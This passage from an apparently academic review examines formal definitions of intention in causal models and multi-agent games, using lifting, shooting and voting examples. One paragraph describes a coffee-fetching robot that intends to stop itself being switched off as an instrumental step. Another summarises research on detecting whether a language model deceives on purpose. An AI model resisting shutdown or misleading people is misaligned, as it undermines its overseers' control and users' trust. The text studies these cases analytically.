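The owner intends the garage to burn, although he would rather keep it, because the insurer pays only if it burns. The payout doesn't depend on the car burning, so losing the car is a side effect. The test therefore distinguishes a means from a side effect even when the agent dislikes both.

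Ward and colleagues compare their definition with the requirements Hal Ashton proposed for a legal definition of intent suitable for algorithms. Their definition meets his requirement that an agent who intends an end also intends the necessary steps towards it. But Ashton also wants a definition to cover *indirect intent*, which includes side effects that are almost certain. The burnt car could count as indirectly intended. Ward and colleagues define only *direct intent*, which requires the agent to want the result, even if only as a means.

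### The expected-utility inequality

The formal version applies to a *policy*, a rule that says what the agent does given what she observes. Suppose she follows policy *π*. She *intentionally causes* the outcomes of the variables in *O* in a setting *e* if one can choose a set of variables *Y* that includes *O*, and a set of settings for each variable in *Y*, such that:

1. The setting *e* belongs to the chosen settings of every variable in *O*.
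2. For at least one policy *π*′ in the reference set,

   EU(*π*) ≤ EU(*π*′; *Y*[*π*] in *W*)

   where *W* stands for all the chosen sets of settings.
3. The inequality fails for every smaller choice of variables or settings.

The left side is what the agent expects from the policy she follows, *π*. The right side is what she would expect from *π*′ if each variable in *Y*, in its chosen settings, took the value it would have had under *π*. In all other settings, the variables follow their usual equations. If the right side is at least as large, she no longer has a reason to prefer *π* to *π*′, so the guaranteed outcomes were her reason for choosing *π*.

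Condition 3 also has an unwelcome result when some settings are much less likely than others. Suppose Ann's winch runs on mains power in 45% of cases, runs on a battery in 5% and fails in the other 50%. Lifting still has an expected payoff of 1. If the load were guaranteed to rise whenever the winch has mains power, she could stand still and expect 1.8, which is more than she gets by lifting. If the rise were guaranteed only when the winch runs on its battery, standing still would give her just 0.2. Guaranteeing it in both cases is sufficient but not minimal. The definition therefore implies that she intends the load to rise when the winch has mains power but not when it runs on its battery, although her reason for lifting is the same. As in the loop case, a seemingly irrelevant detail of the model changes what the agent counts as intending.

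### A recommender and a sleeping user

Ward and colleagues illustrate the definition with an algorithm that recommends videos. A user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the algorithm can infer which. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. The user watches anything that matches the preference or is addictive, and the algorithm gets 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the algorithm always shows addictive content, which gives it an expected payoff of 1. Always showing comedy would give it only 0.5. But if the users who prefer drama were guaranteed to watch anyway, always showing comedy would also give it 1. So the algorithm intentionally causes those users to watch. A comparison with always showing drama gives the same result for users who prefer comedy.

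A policy that matches each user's preference also has an expected payoff of 1. It is already as good as the addictive policy without any outcome being guaranteed, so comparing the two reveals no intended outcome. The example works only if the reference set contains a worse policy. More generally, the test cannot show why an agent chose one of two equally good options over the other.

Now add a user who sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm a higher payoff than if the user watches awake. No policy affects whether this happens. Ward and colleagues use the case for two objections to the 2018 account of bringing about a value:

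- *It attributes intentions about things the agent cannot influence.* The algorithm intends to affect the user's viewing, and sleeping with the app on is the best value this variable might take. By the 2018 definition, the algorithm intends to bring about this result, although it can do nothing to cause it.
- *It denies intentions about results that were the agent's reason for acting.* The algorithm chooses its content to make users watch while they are awake. But this is not the best possible result, so by the 2018 definition the algorithm does not intend it.

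Both objections assume that the model treats watching awake and sleeping with the app on as different values of one variable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's remark about reasonably good results may answer the complaint about denied intentions, since they could count watching awake as good enough. It does not answer the complaint about influence, because sleeping would still qualify. The 2024 definition avoids both problems by testing, separately for each setting, whether guaranteeing the result there would remove the agent's reason for her choice. Ward and colleagues also prove that the accounts partly agree, since an agent who intends to affect a variable in the 2018 sense intentionally causes its outcome, in the 2024 sense, in at least one setting.

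### Intention requires causation

To say what it is to cause an outcome, Ward and colleagues use Halpern's notion of an *actual cause*. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, and Billy would have thrown his rock if she had not. The bottle would have broken without her throw. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy did not throw, it would have stayed whole, so her throw is an actual cause of the breaking. More exactly, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

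- Both the event and the outcome occurred.
- The outcome would not have occurred if the event had been different, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values.
- The event includes nothing superfluous.

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, her decision is an actual cause of that outcome *in her own causal model*. The proof relies on minimality. If the alternative policy led to the same outcome in some setting, guaranteeing the outcome there would change nothing, so one could drop that setting. In every setting that remains, the outcome would therefore have differed under the alternative policy.

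A case from Roderick Chisholm shows why the restriction to the agent's own model matters. A man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. His decisions caused his uncle's death, but in his own model the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he did not intentionally cause the death by running over the pedestrian.

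It follows that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome in a setting where that outcome is the same under every policy. This corollary excludes the sleeping user. It also implies that if Suzy knows Billy will throw whenever she does not, she does not intentionally break the bottle, although her throw is an actual cause of the breaking.

A legal test of intent in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) gives a different answer. Under this test, an agent intends an effect if she would consider her action a failure without it. If Suzy throws at the bottle and it stays whole, she will presumably think she has failed, so she intended to break it. But if she cares only about whether the bottle breaks and is sure it will break anyway, she has no reason to throw. If she still throws, perhaps she wants *her* rock to break it. She can influence whether her rock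 does, and the 2024 definition can count that as intended if the model includes a variable for it.

### Paths from the decision to the payoff

One can draw a causal model as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Ward and colleagues show that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from her decision through the outcome to her payoff. She needs the first part of the path to influence the outcome, and if the second part is missing, guaranteeing the outcome could not make another policy any better for her.

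This *graphical criterion* can rule out an intention before we know any payoffs or probabilities, but it cannot establish one. In the numerical version of the garage fire, the car lies on such a path because the fire destroys it, which lowers the arsonist's payoff, but he does not intend to destroy it. Ward and colleagues prove only that for any graph with a suitable path, there are some equations and probabilities under which the agent intentionally causes the outcome.

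Tom Everitt and colleagues had already found the same criterion for an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has this incentive if her payoff depends on how her decision influences a variable, apart from the decision's other effects. An intention differs from this incentive because it concerns why an agent chose the policy she follows, rather than what would benefit an agent with an optimal policy.

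Both capture *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues as means to something else. For example, a robot that has to fetch coffee must get beans, operate the machine and prevent anyone from switching it off before it finishes. If the outcome of one of these steps were guaranteed, the robot could skip that step and do just as well. The robot therefore intends each step under this test, including staying switched on, even if its designers gave it only the goal of fetching coffee.

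### Later work and the limit to one decision

In 2025 and 2026, other researchers mostly cited the 2024 definition or proposed different measures. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* describes the definition as modelling intentions as instrumental goals, and proposes its own measure, an *intention quotient*. An agent shows commitment to a goal if its quotient stays high from some point on and drops sharply only when the agent believes it has reached the goal or can no longer do so. This captures the stability Bratman expects of an intention, which the guarantee test does not measure directly.

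Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 on five criteria and averaging the scores: purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. They say the method still needs validation. The average indicates how much a system behaves like an intentional agent, but not which outcome it intends, so it could not be used to distinguish the insurance money from the neighbour's car. It therefore complements the guarantee test more than it competes with it.

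*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) addresses a question closer to that of Ward and colleagues. A language model may repeat a common misconception because its training made those words likely, or it may favour a false statement because the statement is expected to mislead someone. Misleading someone would be a reason for the model's choice only in the second case. The paper stresses that making a model's answers more or less truthful does not show which explanation is correct.

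Ward and colleagues' formal definition also presupposes that the agent has a causal model. *Model-Free RL Agents* considers systems that learn which actions bring rewards without learning how those actions change the world. Such a system might meet a legal definition of intention that requires an agent to want a result and to act on the belief that its action might produce it, but the paper concedes that this may stretch "belief" too far. Ward and colleagues offer a separate, behavioural version of their test for when an observer does not know what the agent believes.

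Ward and colleagues' formal definitions cover only one decision by one agent, but that decision can be the choice of a policy for a long series of actions. Other people can appear in the model only as variables with fixed equations, like the user who watches whatever is addictive. Ward and colleagues leave models with several decisions to future work.

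## Applying the test when others choose at the same time

In the one-agent version of the lifting game, a winch took Bob's place. The winch follows a fixed equation, but Bob makes his own choice, which may depend on what he expects Ann to do. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes causal models with several decision-makers. An appendix adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending to bring about an outcome for these models.

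### Structural causal games

A *structural causal game* has variables and arrows, like any causal model, but some of its variables are particular agents' decisions and others are the agents' payoffs. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent sees before choosing. In the lifting game, no arrow connects Ann's decision with Bob's. Arrows run from both decisions to the load and from the load to both payoffs. Because lifting takes effort, an arrow also runs from each decision to that agent's own payoff.

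The decisions have no equations until the agents choose their policies. Once every agent has a policy, the game becomes an ordinary causal model, in which one can intervene on a variable and compute what would have happened.

If Bob lifts with probability 0.5, the model uses a hidden random draw to determine his action. The guarantee test has to compare what happens when Ann lifts with what would have happened, on the same draw, if she had stood still. Since Bob does not see her choice, one draw determines his action in both cases. If he could see it, Hammond and colleagues' construction would use two independent draws, one for his response to each of her actions. His response to her lifting would then give us no information about how he would have responded to her standing still.

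### The three clauses

Let EU(*d*) be an agent's expected payoff from decision *d* when everyone else keeps to a given policy. She *intends to bring about* *Y* = *y* by doing *d* if three clauses hold:

- *Guarantee*: for some set of variables *Z* that includes *Y*, EU(*d*) ≤ EU(*d*′; *Z*[*d*]) for at least one alternative *d*′ under consideration, and this fails for every smaller set within *Z*.
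- *Possibility*: *d* has a positive probability of leading to *y*.
- *Preference*: of the values *Y* might take if she does *d*, none is better for her than *y*.

As before, *Z*[*d*] gives the variables in *Z* the values they would have had under *d*. The clauses are the same as in the one-agent definition, but the expected payoffs now depend on other agents' policies, so one has to specify those policies.

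Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's model describes what the agent herself believes. Hammond and colleagues describe an objective situation whose structure all the agents know, which they think may suit an arbiter or a system designer who judges from outside. Suppose Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to lift or stand still, but he has already decided to stand still. If the model contains his real policy, lifting is worth −1 to her. Standing still is then better even when no outcome is guaranteed, so she intends no outcome by lifting. If the model contains the policy she thinks he has, she can intend the load to rise. For simultaneous choices, the model should contain the policy she thinks he has, because her intention should not depend on a fact hidden from her. Hammond and colleagues expect that relaxing their assumption of common knowledge would allow such subjective definitions.

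### The warehouse robots

Their own example has two robots in a warehouse. Robot one fulfils orders and can move quickly or slowly. If it moves quickly, it breaks something with probability 1/3. Robot two sees which speed robot one has chosen and then decides whether to patrol. If it patrols, it can repair what is broken, but with probability 1/2 it gets in robot one's way and stops it from completing the order. Robot two gets 6 if everything is in working order at the end, and loses 1 for the energy it uses if it patrols.

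When robot one moves quickly, robot two expects a payoff of 6 − 1 = 5 from patrolling and 6 × 2/3 = 4 from staying put, so it patrols. Suppose robot two stays put, but an intervention obstructs robot one wherever a patrol would have done so. Robot two still expects only 4, so it still has a reason to patrol even though the obstruction is guaranteed. Guaranteeing its own payoff instead would remove that reason. Hammond and colleagues conclude that robot two does not intend to obstruct robot one.

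The example is less clear about what robot two does intend. Only its own payoff passes the test, and guaranteeing an agent's payoff would remove almost any reason for acting. The model has no separate variable for whether everything ends up in repair. If we add one and guarantee the value it would have under a patrol, robot two gets 6 by staying put, so it intends the repair.

Robot two also faces a simpler problem than Ann does. It already knows robot one's speed, so it can treat that speed as a fact about its surroundings.

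### Intending the load to rise

In the lifting game, if Ann thinks Bob is as likely to lift as not, her expected payoff from lifting is 1, as it was with the winch. The table shows her expected payoff if she stood still while an intervention guaranteed some of what would have happened had she lifted.

| Guaranteed while Ann stands still | Her expected payoff | At least 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | no |
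| Bob's choice | 0 | no |
| The load's position | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | yes |

Guaranteeing the load's position means the load rises in exactly the cases where Bob lifts. So, as with the winch, Ann intends the load to rise and does not intend to strain at it in vain.

If Bob lifts with probability *q*, she expects 4*q* − 1 from lifting and 4*q* from standing still if the load's position is guaranteed. She intends the rise whenever *q* is above 1/4, not only when it is 1/2. This covers the wide range of cases in which Werner's co-planning failed because she was not certain that Bob would lift. When *q* is 1/4 or below, standing still is at least as good as lifting, even with nothing guaranteed, so an agent who lifts anyway intends no outcome by it.

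This last result is wrong for some team reasoners unless we use the payoffs they act on. Suppose a team reasoner lifts to maximize the pair's total payoff, although she thinks *q* is only 0.2. If we use her own payoffs, lifting is worth −0.2 and, by the test, she doesn't intend the load to rise. But she expects the pair to get a total of 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 if she lifts and −0.2 if she stands still, since Bob may lift alone. If the load were guaranteed to rise whenever Bob lifts, she would expect a total of 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 from standing still. She would then no longer lift, so by the test she does intend the load to rise.

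The test also separates her from an agent with Duijf's motivation who cares only about the highest total her action leaves possible. For this second agent, lifting is worth 6 and standing still is worth 0, whatever Bob does. If we keep computing these numbers from the original table, guaranteeing that the load rises does not make standing still any better. So the second agent does not intend the load to rise. She lifts to do her part in the best profile.

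The test can also distinguish Ann from Carol, who has the same payoff table but values straining alongside Bob rather than the load rising. If the load were guaranteed to rise when Bob lifts, Carol would still get nothing by standing still, so she does not intend the load to rise. A payoff table cannot show this difference because it lists only how much each profile is worth. The causal model also shows which consequences of a profile give it that worth.

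In Hi-Lo, let one variable record whether both play Hi, both play Lo or they mismatch. If Ann thinks Bob will play Hi with probability 0.4, she expects 0.8 from Hi and 0.6 from Lo. If she played Lo but the result were guaranteed to be what it would have been under Hi, she would also expect 0.8. So she intends that both play Hi, even though a mismatch is more likely. If she thinks Bob will play Hi with probability 0.2, she plays Lo, and by the same reasoning she intends that both play Lo. She would prefer that both play Hi, but the preference clause compares only the results that are possible given what she does.

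### Intending Bob to lift

Bob makes the same choice whether or not Ann lifts, so guaranteeing his choice changes nothing. There is no causal path from her action to his, and the test requires one, just as it does for a single agent. Ann therefore does not lift with the intention of getting Bob to lift.

The guarantee test allows Bratman's "I intend that we lift" if we add a variable for whether *both* lift and let the load's position depend on it. Ann's action influences this variable, and if it took the value it would have had if she lifted, the load would rise whenever Bob lifts. So the variable passes the test, and Ann intends that both of them lift without intending that Bob lift. The test allows this combination because the whole can depend on Ann's action when one of its parts does not. Khaitovich and Özgün's logic rules it out, because whoever intends that *p and q* also intends each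 part.

Bratman also expects someone who intends that "we lift" to help the other person do his part where she can. Ann cannot show this disposition by lifting, but she may show it beforehand. Suppose phoning Bob would reduce her payoff by 0.5 and raise the probability that he lifts from 0.5 to 0.9, and she will lift in either case. Her expected payoff is 4 × 0.9 − 1 − 0.5 = 2.1 if she phones and 1 if she does not. If Bob were guaranteed to lift wherever the call would have made him lift, she could skip the call and expect 2.6. She therefore intends Bob to lift when she phones him.

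Several acts, each with a different aim, can thus reveal Ann's attitude to the joint activity. Even then, the test would give the same result if she offered Bob a bribe or tricked him into lifting. To capture Bratman's condition that they lift because of *both* their intentions, the model would also need a variable for what Bob intends.

### Fixed policies and responding policies

In each of these calculations, we kept Bob's policy the same when we changed Ann's action or guaranteed an outcome. Hammond and colleagues call such a change a *post-policy* intervention because it comes after the agents have chosen their policies, so they cannot react to it. Agents know about a *pre-policy* intervention before they choose, so they choose their policies for the changed game.

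To represent both, Hammond and colleagues treat each agent's policy as an additional variable. They also specify a rule for how agents choose, for example that each policy is a best response to the others. Arrows can then run in both directions between Ann's policy and Bob's, even when neither sees the other's action.

They illustrate the difference with a worker who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 if he is hard-working and 2 if he is lazy. The firm sees whether he went to university but not whether he is hard-working. It gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. In one equilibrium, no worker goes to university and the firm hires people without degrees. Since the firm never meets a graduate, any policy towards graduates is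 a best response.

Suppose someone forces the worker to attend without the firm's knowledge. His expected payoff is −1.5 if the firm's policy is to reject graduates and 3.5 if its policy is to hire them. If the firm instead knows in advance that every worker will attend, it does best to hire graduates, because it expects to gain 0.5 by hiring and lose 0.5 by rejecting. The worker's expected payoff is then 3.5.

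The definition of intention takes the policies as given, so it uses post-policy interventions. If Bob learned in advance in the lifting game that the load would rise whenever he lifted, with or without Ann, he would be sure to lift, and Ann could expect 4 instead of 2 by standing still. She would still intend the rise, but half of the 4 comes from Bob's reaction to the guarantee, which was not part of her reason for lifting.

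Whether agents' policies respond to each other matters more when Ann cares about what Bob does. Suppose she is his trainer. She does not care about the load, but his lifting is worth 4 to her because he needs the exercise. Bob still wants the load to rise. If his policy is fixed, her lifting cannot affect his, so she has no reason to lift. But suppose she always lifts, and Bob knows this and has adapted his policy to hers. She gets 4 − 1 = 3. If her policy were to stand still, he would stand still too and she would get 0. If his lifting were guaranteed, she could stand still and get 4. She now intends Bob to lift, because there is a path from her policy to his.

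Such a path does not always create an intention of this kind. In the original game with a responding Bob, Ann also gets 3 from a policy of lifting. But if Bob were guaranteed to lift and Ann stood still, she would get 0, because the load stays on the ground unless she lifts too.

When several agents respond, their game may have more than one equilibrium, so the test may give more than one answer. Suppose the load rises only if Ann, Bob and Dan all lift, with the same costs and benefits as before. If Ann openly adopts a policy of lifting, Bob and Dan face the original lifting game between themselves. If both lift, Ann gets 3, and by the test she intends the load to rise. If neither lifts, she gets −1 and would have done better by standing still, so by the test she has no intended outcome. In a third equilibrium, Bob and Dan randomise, and the test gives the same result as when neither lifts.

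Hammond and colleagues give the whole set of answers in such cases. We can then check whether a claim is true in every equilibrium or only in some, or assign probabilities to the equilibria. If Ann gives probability *r* to Bob and Dan both lifting and 1 − *r* to neither lifting, she expects 4*r* − 1 from lifting, which is the formula for the two-person game with *r* in place of *q*. Once she has a belief about which equilibrium the others will play, we can treat their policies as fixed again.

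For a single simultaneous choice, it makes sense to hold the others' policies fixed, since the other agents cannot react to a change they do not see. It makes sense to let those policies respond when agents make standing commitments, when they have learned how each other behave, or when a designer chooses a policy that others will come to know.

### Two shooters

Ann and Bob each shoot at the same man, and either shot would kill him. His death is worth 10 to each of them, and firing costs nothing. Each is certain that the other will fire and hit. Ann gets 10 whether or not she fires, so not firing is just as good even when no outcome is guaranteed. The empty set is therefore enough, so no minimal set contains a variable. By the test, Ann does not intend the man's death, and by the same reasoning neither does Bob.

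This is hard to accept, because both want him dead and both shoot at him. Ward and colleagues' definition has the same consequence, since it excludes any outcome that is the same under every policy. Guaranteeing several outcomes together solved the case of Louis's bomb, but it does not help here. Louis had two sufficient reasons for one act, whereas here two people each perform an act sufficient to cause the death.

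A defender of the test can accept this result, as in the case of Suzy, who knew that Billy would break the bottle if she did not. If firing had any drawback for Ann, she would leave the shooting to Bob, unless she wanted to take part or to kill the man with her own bullet. But many people will still say that she intended to kill the man, and there are several ways to reach that judgement.

### Doubt about the other shooter

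Ann is unlikely to be certain that Bob will fire and hit. Suppose she gives this a probability of 0.99. She then expects 10 from firing and 9.9 from holding her fire. If the death were guaranteed, holding her fire would also be worth 10. She now meets the guarantee clause, and by Hammond and colleagues' definition she intends the man's death.

Ward and colleagues' definition gives a narrower result because it lets us guarantee the death in some circumstances and not others. Guaranteeing it only where Bob fails is enough to make holding her fire worth 10. Ann therefore intentionally causes the death in the 1% of cases where Bob does not kill the man, but not in the other 99%, which include the case we set out to explain.

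An appeal to doubt also works only when firing reduces Ann's payoff very little. If firing reduces it by 0.05, she expects 9.95 from firing, which is more than 9.9. If firing reduces it by 1, she expects only 9, so holding her fire is better even though nothing is guaranteed. If she fires anyway, the test again identifies no intended outcome, unless we have left something out of her payoffs. And when firing doesn't reduce her payoff at all, the test's result changes abruptly between a probability of 0.99999 and certainty, although she is aiming at the same man for what seems to be the same reason.

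### A more permissive notion of cause

Another reply is that each shot contributes to the death even though neither makes a difference on its own. To apply this idea, one needs to know what each shooter, and the two together, could have prevented. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, connect causes with strategies by turning a causal model into a concurrent game structure. They construct this *causal concurrent game structure* as follows:

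1. Choose the variables that agents control. The values of each variable are that agent's available actions.
2. Rank these variables by their place in the causal order. Agents with the same rank act at the same time, and agents with a higher rank act later.
3. Create a new stage for every combination of actions, so that the structure branches like a tree.
4. At each stage, use the causal model to compute the remaining variables, treating the actions taken so far as interventions.

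Their example is a car with a human driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. The driver and the detector act first, which gives four combinations of actions. The assistant then brakes or keeps driving, so the tree has eight end points. Suppose there is an obstacle and the driver is distracted. According to the causal model, the driver keeps going, the detector sends a signal, the assistant brakes, and the car does not crash. If the detector sent no signal while the others followed the model, the assistant would not brake and the car would crash. The signal is therefore a *but-for cause* of the safe result, meaning that the result would have been different without it.

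Kerkhove and colleagues show that when a group's choice is a but-for cause of an outcome, the group has a strategy for avoiding that outcome, provided everyone else acts as the causal model prescribes. This is a weaker ability than being able to secure the opposite outcome whatever the others do. Kerkhove and colleagues also state the converse, but it holds only if the group has no superfluous members. If we add a bystander to a group that can avoid an outcome, the larger group can avoid it too, but the bystander's choice is not part of the cause. The definition of a cause excludes such members, but the proof from strategies to causes does not rule them out.

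Neither Ann nor Bob has a strategy that saves the man while the other fires, but they can save him if neither fires. So the pair of shots is a but-for cause of the death, and each shot is only part of that cause. The more general definition of an actual cause that Kerkhove and colleagues use does not change this. It lets us hold other variables at their actual values, but when we test Ann's shot, that means holding Bob's at "fired", and the man still dies.

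The lifting game has the same structure when neither agent lifts. They could have raised the load only by lifting together, so their joint inaction causes it to stay down. If both lift, each agent's lifting is a but-for cause of the rise, since either could have prevented it by not lifting.

A more permissive definition of cause would let us treat Bob's shot as not fired, although he did fire. Ann's shot would then decide whether the man dies, so it would count as a cause. But the guarantee test compares expected payoffs, so calling her shot a cause does not change the result. We would also have to change the test to compare her options in the imagined case where Bob does not fire. In that case, firing would be worth 10 and not firing would be worth 0, but not firing would also be worth 10 if the death were guaranteed, so she would intend the death.

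However, the modified test yields too many intentions. Suppose someone pays Ann 5 for firing, and she is still certain that Bob will kill the man. Firing is worth 15 to her and holding her fire is worth 10. If the payment were guaranteed, holding her fire would also be worth 15, so the original test implies that she fires only for the money. In the imagined case without Bob, firing is again worth 15, but holding her fire is worth only 5 with the payment guaranteed and 10 with the death guaranteed. It is worth as much as firing only if both are guaranteed, so the modified test implies that she also fires in order to kill him. Yet she regarded his death as settled, and it played no part in her decision.

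A causal concurrent game structure has no payoffs, so it does not determine which of these verdicts is correct, though Kerkhove and colleagues note that payoffs could be added. Their construction also requires a deterministic model without causal cycles and covers only one setting of the outside circumstances. If Ann is unsure whether Bob's gun will work, each possibility needs its own structure.

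### The two shooters as one agent

One can also apply the test to Ann and Bob as a pair, comparing "both fire" with "neither fires". The pair's payoff is the sum of Ann's and Bob's, so the death is worth 20. Guaranteeing the death raises the value of "neither fires" from 0 to 20, the same as "both fire", so the pair intends the death.

The result depends on which alternatives we compare. If they include "only Ann fires", the pair can get 20 with one shot, and by the test there is again no intention to kill. Leaving out this alternative needs a justification, for example that doing nothing is the natural default.

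It is also unclear why two people should count as one agent. If Ann and Bob planned the killing together, it makes sense to ask what they intended as a pair. If they are strangers who happened to fire at the same moment, the calculation is the same, but it evaluates a decision that no one made. Even when the pair has an intention, we still have to explain what each shooter intended.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) face a similar problem about blame in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, and they assess the group before its members. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least 10 fishermen overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so he does too. A one-agent definition assigns each fisherman almost no blame because none of them thinks he can make much difference, although as a group they are clearly to blame.

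The degree of group blame depends on what the members could have achieved by coordinating and how much this would have cost:

group blame = *δ* · (*N* − *c*) / *N*

Here *δ* is how much less likely the outcome would have been after coordination, and *c* is the extra cost of coordinating and acting differently, or 0 if there is none. *N* determines how much costs count. If several kinds of coordination were feasible, one uses whichever gives the highest result. It does not matter whether the members would have wanted to coordinate.

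In Friedenberg and Halpern's worked example, a bill needs four votes from a committee of seven and fails because five members vote no. One of the five believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that members could apply social pressure at a cost of 100 each, and that each member who did so would raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5 percentage points. If all seven applied pressure, the others' chances would rise to 95%, and the bill's probability of failing would drop by about 0.453 even without her vote. The total cost is 700, and the published figures imply that *N* is 5,000, so the group's blame is 0.453 × 4,300/5,000, or about 0.390.

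Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's blame among its members using the *Shapley value*. This method adds members to the group one at a time and averages, over every possible order, how much each person adds to the group's blame. This member's share is about 0.073, slightly more than an equal share of 0.056. She could also have changed her own vote at a cost of 2,000, which would have made a difference in a small group. A member who could have changed her vote for 500 has a share of about 0.120.

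Suppose the two shooters could have had a conversation, at a cost of 30, that reduced the probability of the death from 1 to 0.2, and let *N* be 100. The pair's blame is 0.8 × 70/100 = 0.56. If neither could have changed anything alone, each gets half of this, or 0.28. The method assigns blame to both shooters even though neither shot made a difference.

However, it does not show that either of them intended the death. If Ann and Bob had no way to communicate, the cost of coordinating would be close to *N* and their blame close to 0, although they would be shooting with the same aim. In the lifting game, the pair can be to blame for an outcome neither wanted. Suppose both want the load to rise but stand still because each expects the other to, when a conversation costing 1 would have led both to lift. The extra cost is 3, including the effort of lifting. If *N* is 10, the pair's blame for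 the load's staying down is 1 × 7/10 = 0.7.

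## Inferring intentions from observed joint behaviour

To apply the guarantee test to Ann, we had to know her payoffs and what she believed about Bob. An observer who watches them at the load knows neither, so he has to infer from the fact that Ann lifted why she did it.

### Three reasons to lift

Suppose Bob has lifted on half of all past occasions, and today Ann lifts. At least three explanations fit:

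- *Best response.* Ann knows Bob's record and cares about her own payoff. She expects 1 from lifting and 0 from standing still.
- *Team reasoning.* Ann knows the record and chooses whatever gives the pair the highest expected total.
- *Mistaken belief.* Ann cares about her own payoff but takes Bob for his brother, who always lifts. She expects 3 from lifting.

The observer would learn little from watching Ann lift again under the same conditions, because she would lift under all three explanations. The observer learns more when Bob's reliability or the payoffs change.

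| What changes | Best response | Team reasoning | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | lifts | lifts | lifts |
| Bob's record drops to 20% | stands still | lifts | lifts |
| Bob's record stays at 50%, but the rise is now worth 1.5 to Ann and 6.5 to Bob | stands still | lifts | lifts |
| Bob's record drops to 20%, and Ann learns who he is | stands still | lifts | stands still |

When Bob's record drops to 20%, the best responder would lose 0.2 on average by lifting, though lifting would still raise the pair's expected total by 0.6. The mistaken Ann thinks the record belongs to another man, so she ignores it and stops lifting only when she learns who Bob is. The change in payoffs, which we assume only Ann hears about, does not change the pair's total. But it lowers the best responder's expected payoff from lifting to −0.25, while the mistaken Ann still expects 0.5.

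Even the last row doesn't prove that Ann is a team reasoner. Someone who decides as an individual but values Bob's payoff as much as her own would compare the same totals and make the same choices. If Bob's record dropped to 10%, that person would stand still, and so would a team reasoner who considers how likely Bob is to lift. A basic team reasoner, who ignores that likelihood, would keep lifting.

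### Running a plan backwards

*Inverse planning* is planning in reverse: it starts from an action and works out which aims would have made it a sensible choice. *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* describes it as the method behind Bayesian *theory of mind*, where theory of mind is the ability to interpret behaviour in terms of mental states.

To use the method on a group, an observer needs a list of hypotheses, each of which says what the agents are aiming at and who is teamed with whom. He gives each hypothesis *h* a prior probability, P(*h*). He also needs a model of how the agents would choose if *h* were true. A common choice is

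P(action | *h*) ∝ exp(*β* · value of the action under *h*)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and *β* measures how reliably agents pick the better action. If *β* is 0, they choose at random, and as it grows, they almost always choose the best action. Bayes' rule then gives the updated probabilities:

P(*h* | actions) ∝ P(*h*) · P(actions | *h*)

Let the priors for the three explanations of Ann's lifting be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let *β* be 5. Ann has two actions, so under the model she lifts with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−5*d*)), where *d* is how much better lifting is than standing still. Suppose the observer sees her lift three times, under the conditions in the first, second and fourth rows of the table above.

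| After seeing Ann lift | Best response | Team reasoning | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| No observation yet | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Bob's record is 50% | 0.598 | 0.301 | 0.100 |
| Bob's record is 20% | 0.294 | 0.523 | 0.183 |
| Bob's record is 20%, and Ann knows who he is | 0.126 | 0.795 | 0.079 |

The first lift changes almost nothing. For the second, *d* is −0.2 for the best responder, 0.6 for the team reasoner and 3 for the mistaken Ann, so they lift with probabilities of 0.269, 0.953 and almost 1. Multiplying these by the previous probabilities gives 0.161, 0.287 and 0.100. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.548, gives the third row.

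The three lifts together multiply the odds of team reasoning against best response by about 12.6. An observer who began at 100 to 1 against team reasoning would still be at about 8 to 1 against it. If *β* were 1 instead of 5, the same lifts would multiply the odds by only 2.7, because a less reliable agent often lifts for no good reason. Bayes' rule distributes probability only among the hypotheses on the observer's list. This list leaves out the individual who values both payoffs equally, so the calculation assigns her share of the probability to the team reasoner.

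### Cooperative and competitive intentions

*Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues, 2016) presents a model of players who infer each other's intentions from their behaviour. In its games, two players move around a grid, choosing their moves simultaneously. A player loses 1 point for each attempted move and gains 10 for reaching their own goal. The round ends as soon as either player reaches a goal, so both can gain the 10 points only if they arrive on the same turn.

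No single move in these games counts as cooperating. The model instead gives each player two ways of planning:

- In the *cooperative* mode, a player imagines a single agent who controls both players and maximizes a weighted sum of their payoffs, then does her own part in that agent's plan.
- In the *competitive* mode, she maximizes her own payoff on the assumption that the other player heads for his goal as if he were alone.

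After each round, each player uses Bayes' rule to infer whether the other intended to cooperate or compete. How much she learns depends on the game. In a coordination game, two players may both reach their goals by luck, so their success is weak evidence of a cooperative intention. In a social dilemma, where each could gain by competing, only cooperative intentions are consistent with both reaching their goals.

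The cooperative mode has the same problem with ties as the team reasoners at the two staircases. In one game, one player has to walk around the other, and whoever takes the detour gets 7 points while the other gets 9. If the imagined agent weights the two players equally, it does not matter who takes the detour. The model breaks the tie by using past rounds to infer the weights. If one player took the detour last time, both come to expect her to take it again. When two plans are equally good for both players, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise, the model favours whichever has worked before.

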